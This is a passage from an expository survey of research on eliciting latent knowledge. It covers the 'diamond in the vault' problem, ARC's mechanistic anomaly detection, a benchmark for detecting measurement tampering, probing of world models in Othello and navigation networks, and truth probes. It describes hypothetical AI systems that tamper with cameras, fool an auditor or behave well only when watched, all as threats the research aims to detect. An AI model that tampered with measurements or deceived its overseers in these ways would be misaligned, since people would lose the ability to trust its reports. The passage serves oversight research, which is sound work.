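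Chan and colleagues were also worried that almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis, nobody had run a major experiment. Wentworth had done some small checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but said he was mainly trying to find the right theory quickly. The group working on it has stayed small. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the group has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

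### Evidence from separately trained networks

Most of the evidence on whether different systems learn the same concepts comes from machine learning research outside Wentworth's project, and by 2023 it was mixed. A review by Chan and colleagues cites image networks that had developed similar internal circuits, and AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and came to represent some of the concepts human players use. But in another study the review cites, networks trained on a small algebra problem learned different representations, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order.

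In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even if one learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the idea that images and texts are projections of one underlying reality, so better models of either should approach the same description of it. Wentworth and Lorell cite the work as evidence that modern networks largely converge.

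To compare two networks whose activations have no units in common, researchers can look at which items each network treats as similar. One such measure uses nearest neighbours. Give both networks the same $n$ items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. For each item $i$, list the $k$ items with the closest activations in network $A$, and do the same in network $B$. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

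$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, unrelated networks would score about 1 percent.

Measures of similarity can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise its similarity scores. This could happen when researchers report the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 possible pairs, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger networks have more chances to score well by luck. The paper corrects for this by calibrating each score against the score expected from networks with nothing in common. Without such a correction, evidence that larger networks are more alike is hard to interpret.

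Two networks might both represent a spaniel as more like a terrier than like a lorry, but differ in how much more. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates such relations from the distances between items and finds more convergence in the relations. The pattern held when the researchers replaced straight-line distances with ones that follow the shape of the data. The paper also notes that earlier comparisons had found both shared structure and substantial differences, depending on how researchers trained the networks and which measure they used. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar difficulty within a single network, because training an autoencoder on it twice can give different lists of features.

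Few of these studies examined models that predict the results of actions, as the SmartVault's predictor does. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this case largely unexplored and investigates whether training for consistent predictions makes such models more alike. It compares neighbours and also discusses model stitching, in which researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and check whether the combined network still works. Stitching is closer to translation than a similarity score is, because the second network must be able to use what the first computed.

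The hypothesis might also be tested by comparing networks with brains. If both approach an accurate description of the world, whatever makes networks more like one another should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* set out to test this prediction. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, points out that researchers need to establish whether separately trained models of the recordings become more alike before taking similarity between networks and such recordings as evidence of convergence.

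Even strong convergence among today's networks might reflect the data they share. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to measure, so a network that predicts a caption has to learn the categories of the caption's language. Critics of universality argue that networks may be converging on the world as seen through human instruments and theories, and not on divisions that any mind would find. Such convergence would only weakly support Wentworth's claim about minds in general, but it would still help researchers find human concepts in networks trained on human data. This advantage could shrink if later systems learned mainly from their own experiments or from sensors that people can't interpret.

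Similarity scores are also weak evidence of whether networks share the distinction that ELK requires. Two networks could group thousands of ordinary photographs in the same way, with diamonds near other jewels, while only one represented the difference between a diamond in the room and a perfect picture of one placed over the camera lens. Images from a covered lens would be rare or absent in the test set, so this difference between the networks would hardly affect the score.

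## 2022 to 2026: explaining predictions instead of asking questions

A dishonest reporter might pass every consistency check in the ELK report by adjusting its answers until they agree, so the report also suggested examining why they agree. An honest reporter's answers agree because they all describe the same predicted events, while a human simulator's agree because one person could believe all of them. ARC considered this approach its best candidate for a solution and, according to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), shifted almost all its effort to it during 2022.

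The resulting approach doesn't use a reporter. Researchers would explain why the predictor forecasts a safe diamond in ordinary cases, then check whether the same explanation accounts for its forecast for each new plan. This requires a precise definition of "explain", and proof is too strict a standard. If a network simulates physics in detail, nobody expects to prove from its weights that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there a moment later. ARC wanted a kind of explanation that was weaker than proof but still based on reasoning about the weights, rather than on running the network many times to see what it does.

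### Estimates that arguments can revise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, started from the way mathematicians estimate things they can't prove. For any two quantities,

$$\mathbb{E}[XY]=\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average and the covariance measures how far $X$ and $Y$ rise and fall together. Someone who knows nothing about how the two are related can provisionally treat the covariance as zero. This is the presumption of independence. A heuristic argument combines it with ordinary deduction, and anyone who notices a connection can revise the estimate.

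The paper's main example is pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. In 2022 nobody had proved that there are infinitely many, but a rough count is easy. Of the first million whole numbers, 78,498 are prime, or about 7.85 percent. If the primality of $x$ told us nothing about $x+2$, both would be prime about 0.616 percent of the time. The estimate then changes as people point out connections:

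| Connection taken into account | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,162 |
| If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too | 12,324 |
| Neither number can be a multiple of 3, except 3 itself | 9,243 |
| The same for 5 | 8,665 |
| The same for all larger primes | 8,136 |

The true count is 8,169, so the observation about odd numbers, though correct, by itself moves the estimate further from the truth. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect this to happen sometimes even with the best method. A revision can also overturn an estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts 6,162 pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each such pair is even, and 2 is the only even prime, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

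The paper's goal is a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a valid proof, the estimator always gives an answer. Its estimates should at least be consistent with each other. For example, suppose that $A$ and $B$ are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1, so the four estimates should sum to 1. A program that always guesses halfway between the provable lower and upper bounds fails this requirement, because it estimates each product as 1/2, for a total of 2.

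The paper lists six such requirements, and the three researchers knew of no estimator that met them all. But they sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing informal argument of this kind for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal definition nobody can measure how often an equally convincing argument supports something false.

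### The normal reason for an image of a diamond

The same reasoning applies to the guarded room. Suppose again that the diamond is there with probability 0.9 and that a photograph independently covers each of two lenses with probability 0.05. Each camera shows a diamond with probability 0.905, so under the presumption of independence, both do with probability 0.819. A good predictor forecasts two diamonds more often than that. Once someone points out that both images depend on the same diamond, the estimate becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.90025. Of this, 0.9 comes from cases where the diamond is there, and only 0.00025 from cases where it is gone and photographs cover both lenses.

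Mechanistic anomaly detection uses this kind of explanation to judge new plans. Researchers collect trusted cases in which the diamond looks safe and really is. They explain why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases, in terms of its weights and the kinds of input it receives. When a new plan leads to the same forecast, they test whether the explanation accounts for this forecast too, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

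In ARC's example, the normal explanation for an unchanging video image of a diamond is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same, but now because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-by-atom replica would not fit the normal explanation. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the swap is an enormous disturbance that someone designed to end in the same arrangement.

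People supply trusted cases and a description of what the cameras show. The method treats a safe diamond only as whatever normally produces that picture, so nobody has to define a diamond, find it among the predictor's activations, or hope that training produces a direct translator.

People may have missed some tampering in the trusted cases, so ARC lets an explanation leave out a small share of them, $\varepsilon$. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 90 percent of the trusted cases because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.99 percent because a lock held, and in 0.01 percent because of unnoticed tampering. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 percent, an explanation may omit the tampering but not the lock. The test uses whichever permitted explanation covers the new case worst. A new plan that relies on tampering therefore fails, because an explanation without tampering covers none of it, while a plan that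 relies on the lock passes, because every permitted explanation covers it. The test stops working when ordinary cases have too many separate causes. With a thousand equally common causes, an explanation could omit any one of them, so every plan would look suspicious.

A more serious problem is that an image has many causes. This was also the obstacle to Arbital's suggestion to define diamond as whatever caused certain pictures. If nobody attempted a robbery in the trusted cases, the absence of robbers is part of the normal reason for the image. The test may then reject both tampering and a clever new way of stopping a thief.

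ARC's proposed remedy adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The diamond is safe after both a quiet night and a foiled robbery, and a safe diamond affects both sensors. ARC would look for an explanation of each sensor's reading in the new case that explains as little as possible of why the sensors agree, but still explains why they agree in the trusted cases. If a robber tampered with both sensors, the explanation can attribute each reading to the robber and leave out the fact that one robber produced both. If the AI stopped the robber, both readings depend on the diamond being safe, and the explanation must include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because the trusted cases can't be explained without it. Natural latents use a similar idea. ARC set the remedy aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

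Someone would also have to find the explanations. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that this becomes an ordinary search problem once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a program that can check one. ARC still thought there was a good chance that the search would be impossible. It took some comfort in the fact that gradient descent seemed unable to learn the direct translator in its hardest examples, even from correct labels, so every approach to ELK might fail on them.

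### A benchmark for tampered measurements

Researchers can study the task without waiting for a theory of explanation. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research built four text datasets for *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), in which measurements sometimes show a success that didn't happen. One dataset turns the diamond problem into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault containing a diamond, then runs commands from a protector and a robber. Three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example the robber takes the diamond, but a hard rock satisfies the hardness check and altered functions report the expected shine and description.

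The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. It learned from 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 percent of the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive although the diamond was gone, but the training data did not label these programs. A detection method had to give real diamonds higher scores than faked ones. The researchers measured its performance as the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake, so guessing gives 0.5.

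One method used examples of failed tampering to look for successful tampering. If the vault is shiny and hard but its description doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish such contradictory cases from trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all three measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would leave similar traces.

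On the diamond programs, this probe and three other methods beat simple baselines, but none matched a model trained on the true answers. Another collection consists of stories about an AI that must reach a profit target and may plan to fool its auditor instead. The tampering probe did best there too, but it fell far short of a model trained on the true answers, which was almost perfect. Probes trained only on trusted stories tended to rank faked profits above real ones. On a collection of functions that might pass their tests while being wrong, the simple baselines beat all the new methods, and even a model trained on the true answers did poorly.

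These models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The tampering came from people or GPT-4, not from an AI that was trying to succeed. The methods looked for statistical traces in activations rather than building explanations. The results show that a network trained only on measurements can contain usable evidence of tampering, but they don't test whether ARC's approach would find more of it.

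### Estimating events too rare to observe

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the easier-to-measure goal of predicting a network's outputs from its weights more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. One use is estimating how often a network will do something so rare that testers would never see it, which is called low probability estimation.

Suppose a catastrophic action requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Testers would need about $10^{18}$ random inputs to see the action once. Someone who understood the network well enough to separate the conditions could estimate each probability from a few million inputs and multiply the results. If one hidden trigger caused all three conditions, they would not be independent, and this estimate would be far too low because the true probability would be one in a million.

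Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for simple layered networks with random weights. The usual way to find such a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. Their method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and estimates, layer by layer, the average of each activation and how pairs of activations vary together, without running the network on any inputs. For greater accuracy, it also tracks relations among three or more activations. It ignores the relations it doesn't track, which works much like the presumption of independence.

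For a network with $n$ units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$. The new method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof covers networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions, and it requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each and a more common kind of unit, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

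A random network is the easiest case for this approach because it has learned nothing. Different units in the same layer are only weakly related, so a default guess is already close. Training creates strong relations among units, and a predictor that represents a diamond would contain many of them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that ARC hopes to handle these relations by watching a network during training, detecting structure as it forms, and turning that structure into advice that improves the estimator. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but these are again for random networks.

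### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, then published a series of posts on obstacles to its plans, which ARC announced on its website. He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appear together in its training data, and the full reason lies in American politics. An explanation has to include such facts as assumptions. But if it can also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as an assumption, it can't reveal when a model behaves well only because someone is watching.

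An explanation could also contain too much. A model might represent the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the connection between them. An automatic search for better explanations might use its whole budget discovering gravity, which the model doesn't represent, before it reaches anything relevant to deception. Other explanations depend on goals, as when someone expects food in a shop because competent employees want the shelves full. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

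Matolcsi also expected too many false alarms. ARC had also proposed reducing them by removing parts of a plan and checking what the cameras would show. Half-finished tampering might leave a diamond on one screen and an empty pedestal on the other, while a half-finished defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still match. Matolcsi pointed out that this fails if a robber is also attacking the cameras. A half-finished defence would then protect only some of them, so an honest plan would look like tampering. It is also unclear what half of a plan would mean if the AI hired people to do the tampering.

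Soon after the posts appeared, one ARC researcher agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of unexplained facts, because any model that might pose a danger learns from real data. A reply from ARC in 2026 changed the plan. ARC now intends to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to accept unexplained facts only about the data. For instance, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the same amount of chess. ARC would prefer the facts about the data to be simple, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should look for something simpler that explains it.

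This answers the objection that ARC had no principled place to draw the line, but makes the plan more ambitious, as the reply acknowledged. The plan depends on first being able to explain trained networks. ARC expected to test the treatment of real data only after it could explain networks that work in purely computational settings, such as a Python interpreter.

### ARC's programme in 2026

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and set out its position in *Returning to ARC* in the summer of 2026. The plan relies on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, which he gives a less than even chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so a process like gradient descent could explain what gradient descent has built. For now, he writes, the only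 way to find out how often GPT-5.6 will solve randomly generated maths problems is to give it the problems.

He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If it fails, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. On its website, ARC likewise describes its current work as outperforming random sampling, and presents mechanistic explanation as the most promising route to the broader aims of the ELK report.

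Researchers have recently paid little attention to the original use of the explanations, which was to tell a diamond in the room from a picture of one. Christiano still believes that explanations would let people define a goal by what causes the cameras to show a diamond. He has left that step for later because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.

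## 2022 to 2026: testing whether trained networks contain a world model

Researchers who proposed ways to translate, question or explain a predictor all assumed that it contains a world model, though Christiano and colleagues admitted that it might not. From 2022, researchers tested this assumption on networks trained in small artificial worlds, where they knew the true state at every step and could look for it in the networks' activations.

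### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from a list of the squares already played. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 tournament games.

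The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the tournament version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, misclassified at least 20 percent of squares. A probe with one extra layer misclassified only 1.7 percent, but it misclassified about 26 percent when applied to an untrained network.

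A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it left out. The unaltered network made 2.68 errors per position, and the altered one made 0.12. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

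Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn, so no fixed weighted sum of the network's activations can identify black discs on every turn. On the version trained on random games, linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75 percent accuracy, while those for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6 percent.

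This is a small, harmless ontology mismatch. The network represented the board correctly, but in terms that the first researchers had not tried. With the right terms, changing that representation was simple. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer turned "yours" into "mine" and cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

The board representation does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves can often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board can. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Editing the board representation at that stage still changes the predicted moves, so the network seems to use both the board and simpler rules. A reporter that read the board perfectly could therefore still miss the reason for a particular prediction.

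### Good directions from an impossible map

Predicting legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board still makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

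They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is possible from only one of those states, the network should allow it only after the sequence that leads there. The researchers applied these tests to networks trained to give turn-by-turn directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Some of the training routes used the start and end points of real taxi rides.

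One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Same continuations from the same state | Real differences between states detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
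| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The first network found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time, and a probe could usually recover the network's current location. But the network rarely treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by the third network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. They then added errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, and the reconstruction looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the network's strange map.

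The problem showed up when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. When they replaced 1 percent of the first network's turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. When they replaced 10 percent, it fell to 8 percent. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74 percent of the time when they replaced 75 percent of its turns.

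On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well, while the one trained on tournament games failed to group most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. Varied training data seem to help a network track the state better. A predictor trained mainly on ordinary nights in the guarded room might therefore have a poor model of the unusual plans its owner most needs to understand.

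### Planets without gravity

In 2020 Alex Flint imagined a network that learns to predict the planets' movements. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran much the same experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, training a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then trained the network a little further, or fine-tuned it, to predict the force on each planet. If it had organised what it knew around Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions for our own solar system were poor. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 other systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In one sample the force depended on $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, where $m_1$ is one of the two masses, and the other four samples each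 gave a different formula. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The simulated planets did not affect one another, so each followed a simple closed curve around its sun. A network can continue such a curve without representing force, much as Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. On this reading, the network has a world model, but its ontology does not include gravity. The changing formulas also suggest that the network learned a collection of local rules instead of one alternative theory.

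Vafa and colleagues also tested how networks trained on Othello learn new facts about the board. They assigned each board position a random label, fine-tuned a network on a few examples, and checked its answers for other games. Two games that lead to the same position should get the same answer, and games that lead to different positions should often get different answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second. A network of the same design with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

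The trained network tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. This is worrying for training a reporter on a few labelled cases. A real diamond and a perfect photograph of it over the camera lens also lead to the same next frame, so a network that groups situations this way would extend the label "safe" from one to the other. The result doesn't contradict the Othello probes, because the activations can contain the board even if further training makes little use of it.

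### Proofs that capable agents have a model

Experiments on particular networks can't show what every capable system must contain, but in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a general result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal Bayes net, whose arrows also determine the effects of intervening on a variable.

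Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. In the proof, an observer mixes interventions in varying proportions and notes where the agent changes its decision. For almost all environments of the kind considered, these points reveal every causal link and probability that matters to the agent's utility, even for variables the agent can't see. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

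The theorem assumes that the agent makes good decisions under a very large set of changes, knows which change has occurred, and can't affect the environment through its decisions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) removed the last restriction by considering agents that pursue goals over many steps. They assumed an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and reach.

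Suppose pressing a switch closes a door with an unknown probability $p$. An observer tells an agent that it can succeed either by turning left and then having the door close at most $k$ times in 100 presses, or by turning right and then having the door close more than $k$ times. A competent agent's first turn shows which outcome is more likely. If $p$ is 0.7, the agent's choice will switch from right to left as $k$ increases past about 70, so the observer can estimate $p$ without looking inside the agent.

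Let $n$ be the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle, and suppose that its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. The estimate $\hat p$ then satisfies

$$|\hat p-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.069 for goals of 100 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,000. An agent that optimizes only for the next step needs no such model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that completely failed at some goals.

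Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help people oversee agents that know more than they do, because the agent's model can in principle be extracted. But the theorem recovers the model from the agent's behaviour as a whole. It does not identify which activations hold the model or show that the agent uses it to plan. The observer must also state the goals in terms of the environment's states. Learning about the diamond this way would therefore raise the problem of ontology identification again, because its owner would have to give the agent the goal "the diamond is in the room" and know that the agent was not pursuing "the camera shows a diamond" instead.

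*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the full state, as long as their goals concern the real state. If the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent rewarded for what the camera shows. Even an agent with an accurate model may not describe it honestly. Friedl and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, assume this kind of capable agent in their impossibility result.

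### Whether a representation keeps its meaning

Arbital had predicted that an agent's goal could stop referring to anything when the agent reorganised its world model. For a trained network, the equivalent question is whether the activations that represent a concept today will still represent it after more training, in a larger model or later in a conversation. There is little evidence on this, and most of it dates from 2026 and concerns properties of text, such as whether a request is harmful, rather than objects such as diamonds. None of the studies below follows a concept through a change comparable to the one from classical to quantum physics.

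*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the clearest test of whether probes still work after a model is trained further. Tsatsos trained probes on four language models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar wording, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. Tsatsos then ran the probes unchanged on two later versions of each model, one trained as a chat assistant and the other trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

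Further training had rotated the direction pointing from harmless to harmful activations by 17 to 35 degrees. A rotation of 35 degrees would by itself preserve $\cos 35^\circ$, or about 82 percent, of the separation between the two groups along the old direction. The probes still worked, and their probability of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one never fell by more than 0.015. But a stable probe can still measure something other than harmfulness. On a second set of prompts, these probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

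Further training may change how a model uses a representation more than it changes the representation itself. *Represented but misread* (2026) tracked information about who wrote a text through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Probes placed within the text transferred between the earlier and later models with little loss, but post-training had reorganised the activations at the position where the model produces its answer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour quickly while representations drift slowly. This is mildly encouraging for eliciting latent knowledge, since a model trained to give worse answers might still hold the information behind better ones.

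Researchers know much less about initial training, when a network changes most. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to forecast how well later versions of a model would do on tests. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, one kind of probe trained on an early version still scored about 0.75 on the final model, while another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56. These probes predict a model's test performance, so they are only indirect evidence about its concepts.

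Models of different sizes have different numbers of activations, so a probe trained on one can't be used directly on another. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by the angles between its activations and those of a shared set of examples. A probe that takes these angles as input can work on models of different sizes. These probes sometimes transferred well between models of very different sizes and sometimes transferred poorly, which fits other researchers' findings that separately trained networks partly converge.

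How stable a representation is within a single run seems to depend on the task. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a network that solves number puzzles. The network's representation of the puzzle appeared at the fourth layer, and probes trained at the end of the clues kept working throughout the solution.

Conversation gave a very different result. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured the separation as

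$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score, $q_i$ is a question, and $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are its true and false answers. A negative margin means that the model represents false answers as the true ones.

The margin became negative when a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. A probe might flip like this if it tracked what the model was about to say instead of what was true. The researchers therefore trained new probes on both ordinary and reversed conversations. These probes also flipped in a conversation where the model came to describe itself as conscious and in another where it came to describe itself as a god, but only on questions related to the topic. The margin for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

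Replaying a script written by another model had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself. A science-fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be adopting a role that the conversation suggests. If so, the probe may be detecting what is true for that character. Everitt and colleagues had imagined a similar reversal after retraining, but this one happened without any change to the weights.

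## 2022 to 2026: searching activations for what a model believes

Truth probes matter for eliciting latent knowledge because they don't depend on the model's answers. If the predictor's activations contain its own judgement of whether the diamond is in the room, a probe might find that judgement. But critics had doubted that such probes find a model's own beliefs, well before Lampinen and colleagues saw a truth probe reverse its readings.

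### Probes trained on labelled statements

To train a supervised probe for truth, researchers collect statements that people can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Alan Turing invented the power loom". They give each statement to a language model and record the activations of one layer at the last word, since in most such models only the last word's activations can reflect the whole sentence. The simplest probe then computes

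$$p=\sigma(\theta\cdot a+b)$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model's weights don't change, and the probe never sees the words.

Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on some subjects, such as cities and companies, and found that they also worked on others. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with Meta's LLaMA 30B. On scientific facts, probes trained on other subjects were right 81 to 83 percent of the time. They then negated some of the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing. A probe that always ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18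 percent, so these probes seem to have often given a sentence and its negation the same label. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53 to 60 percent.

More varied sentences might fix the problem with negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think a deeper one would remain. Researchers can label only statements they are sure about, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could detect any of these properties and still do well. One that detected "most people believe this" would answer much as a human simulator does. A linear probe is far too small to simulate a person, but a model trained on human writing may already represent what people believe, and the probe would only have to read that representation.

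### Contrast-consistent search

People also can't provide labels for the questions that matter most, because they don't know the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks in the activations for a feature that follows the same logical rules as truth. For example, if a statement is true with probability 0.9, its negation should be true with probability 0.1. They expected few other features of a language model to obey this rule.

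For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text $x^+$ that answers "Yes" and another $x^-$ that answers "No". A probe could easily tell these apart by the answer word alone. To prevent this, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. The probe $p$ then gives each text a probability of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

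$$L=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from achieving this by always answering 0.5. For the question about cats, four possible pairs of outputs have these losses:

| $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
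| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method can divide statements into two groups without determining which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each division both ways and kept the better result, so accuracy could not fall below 50 percent.

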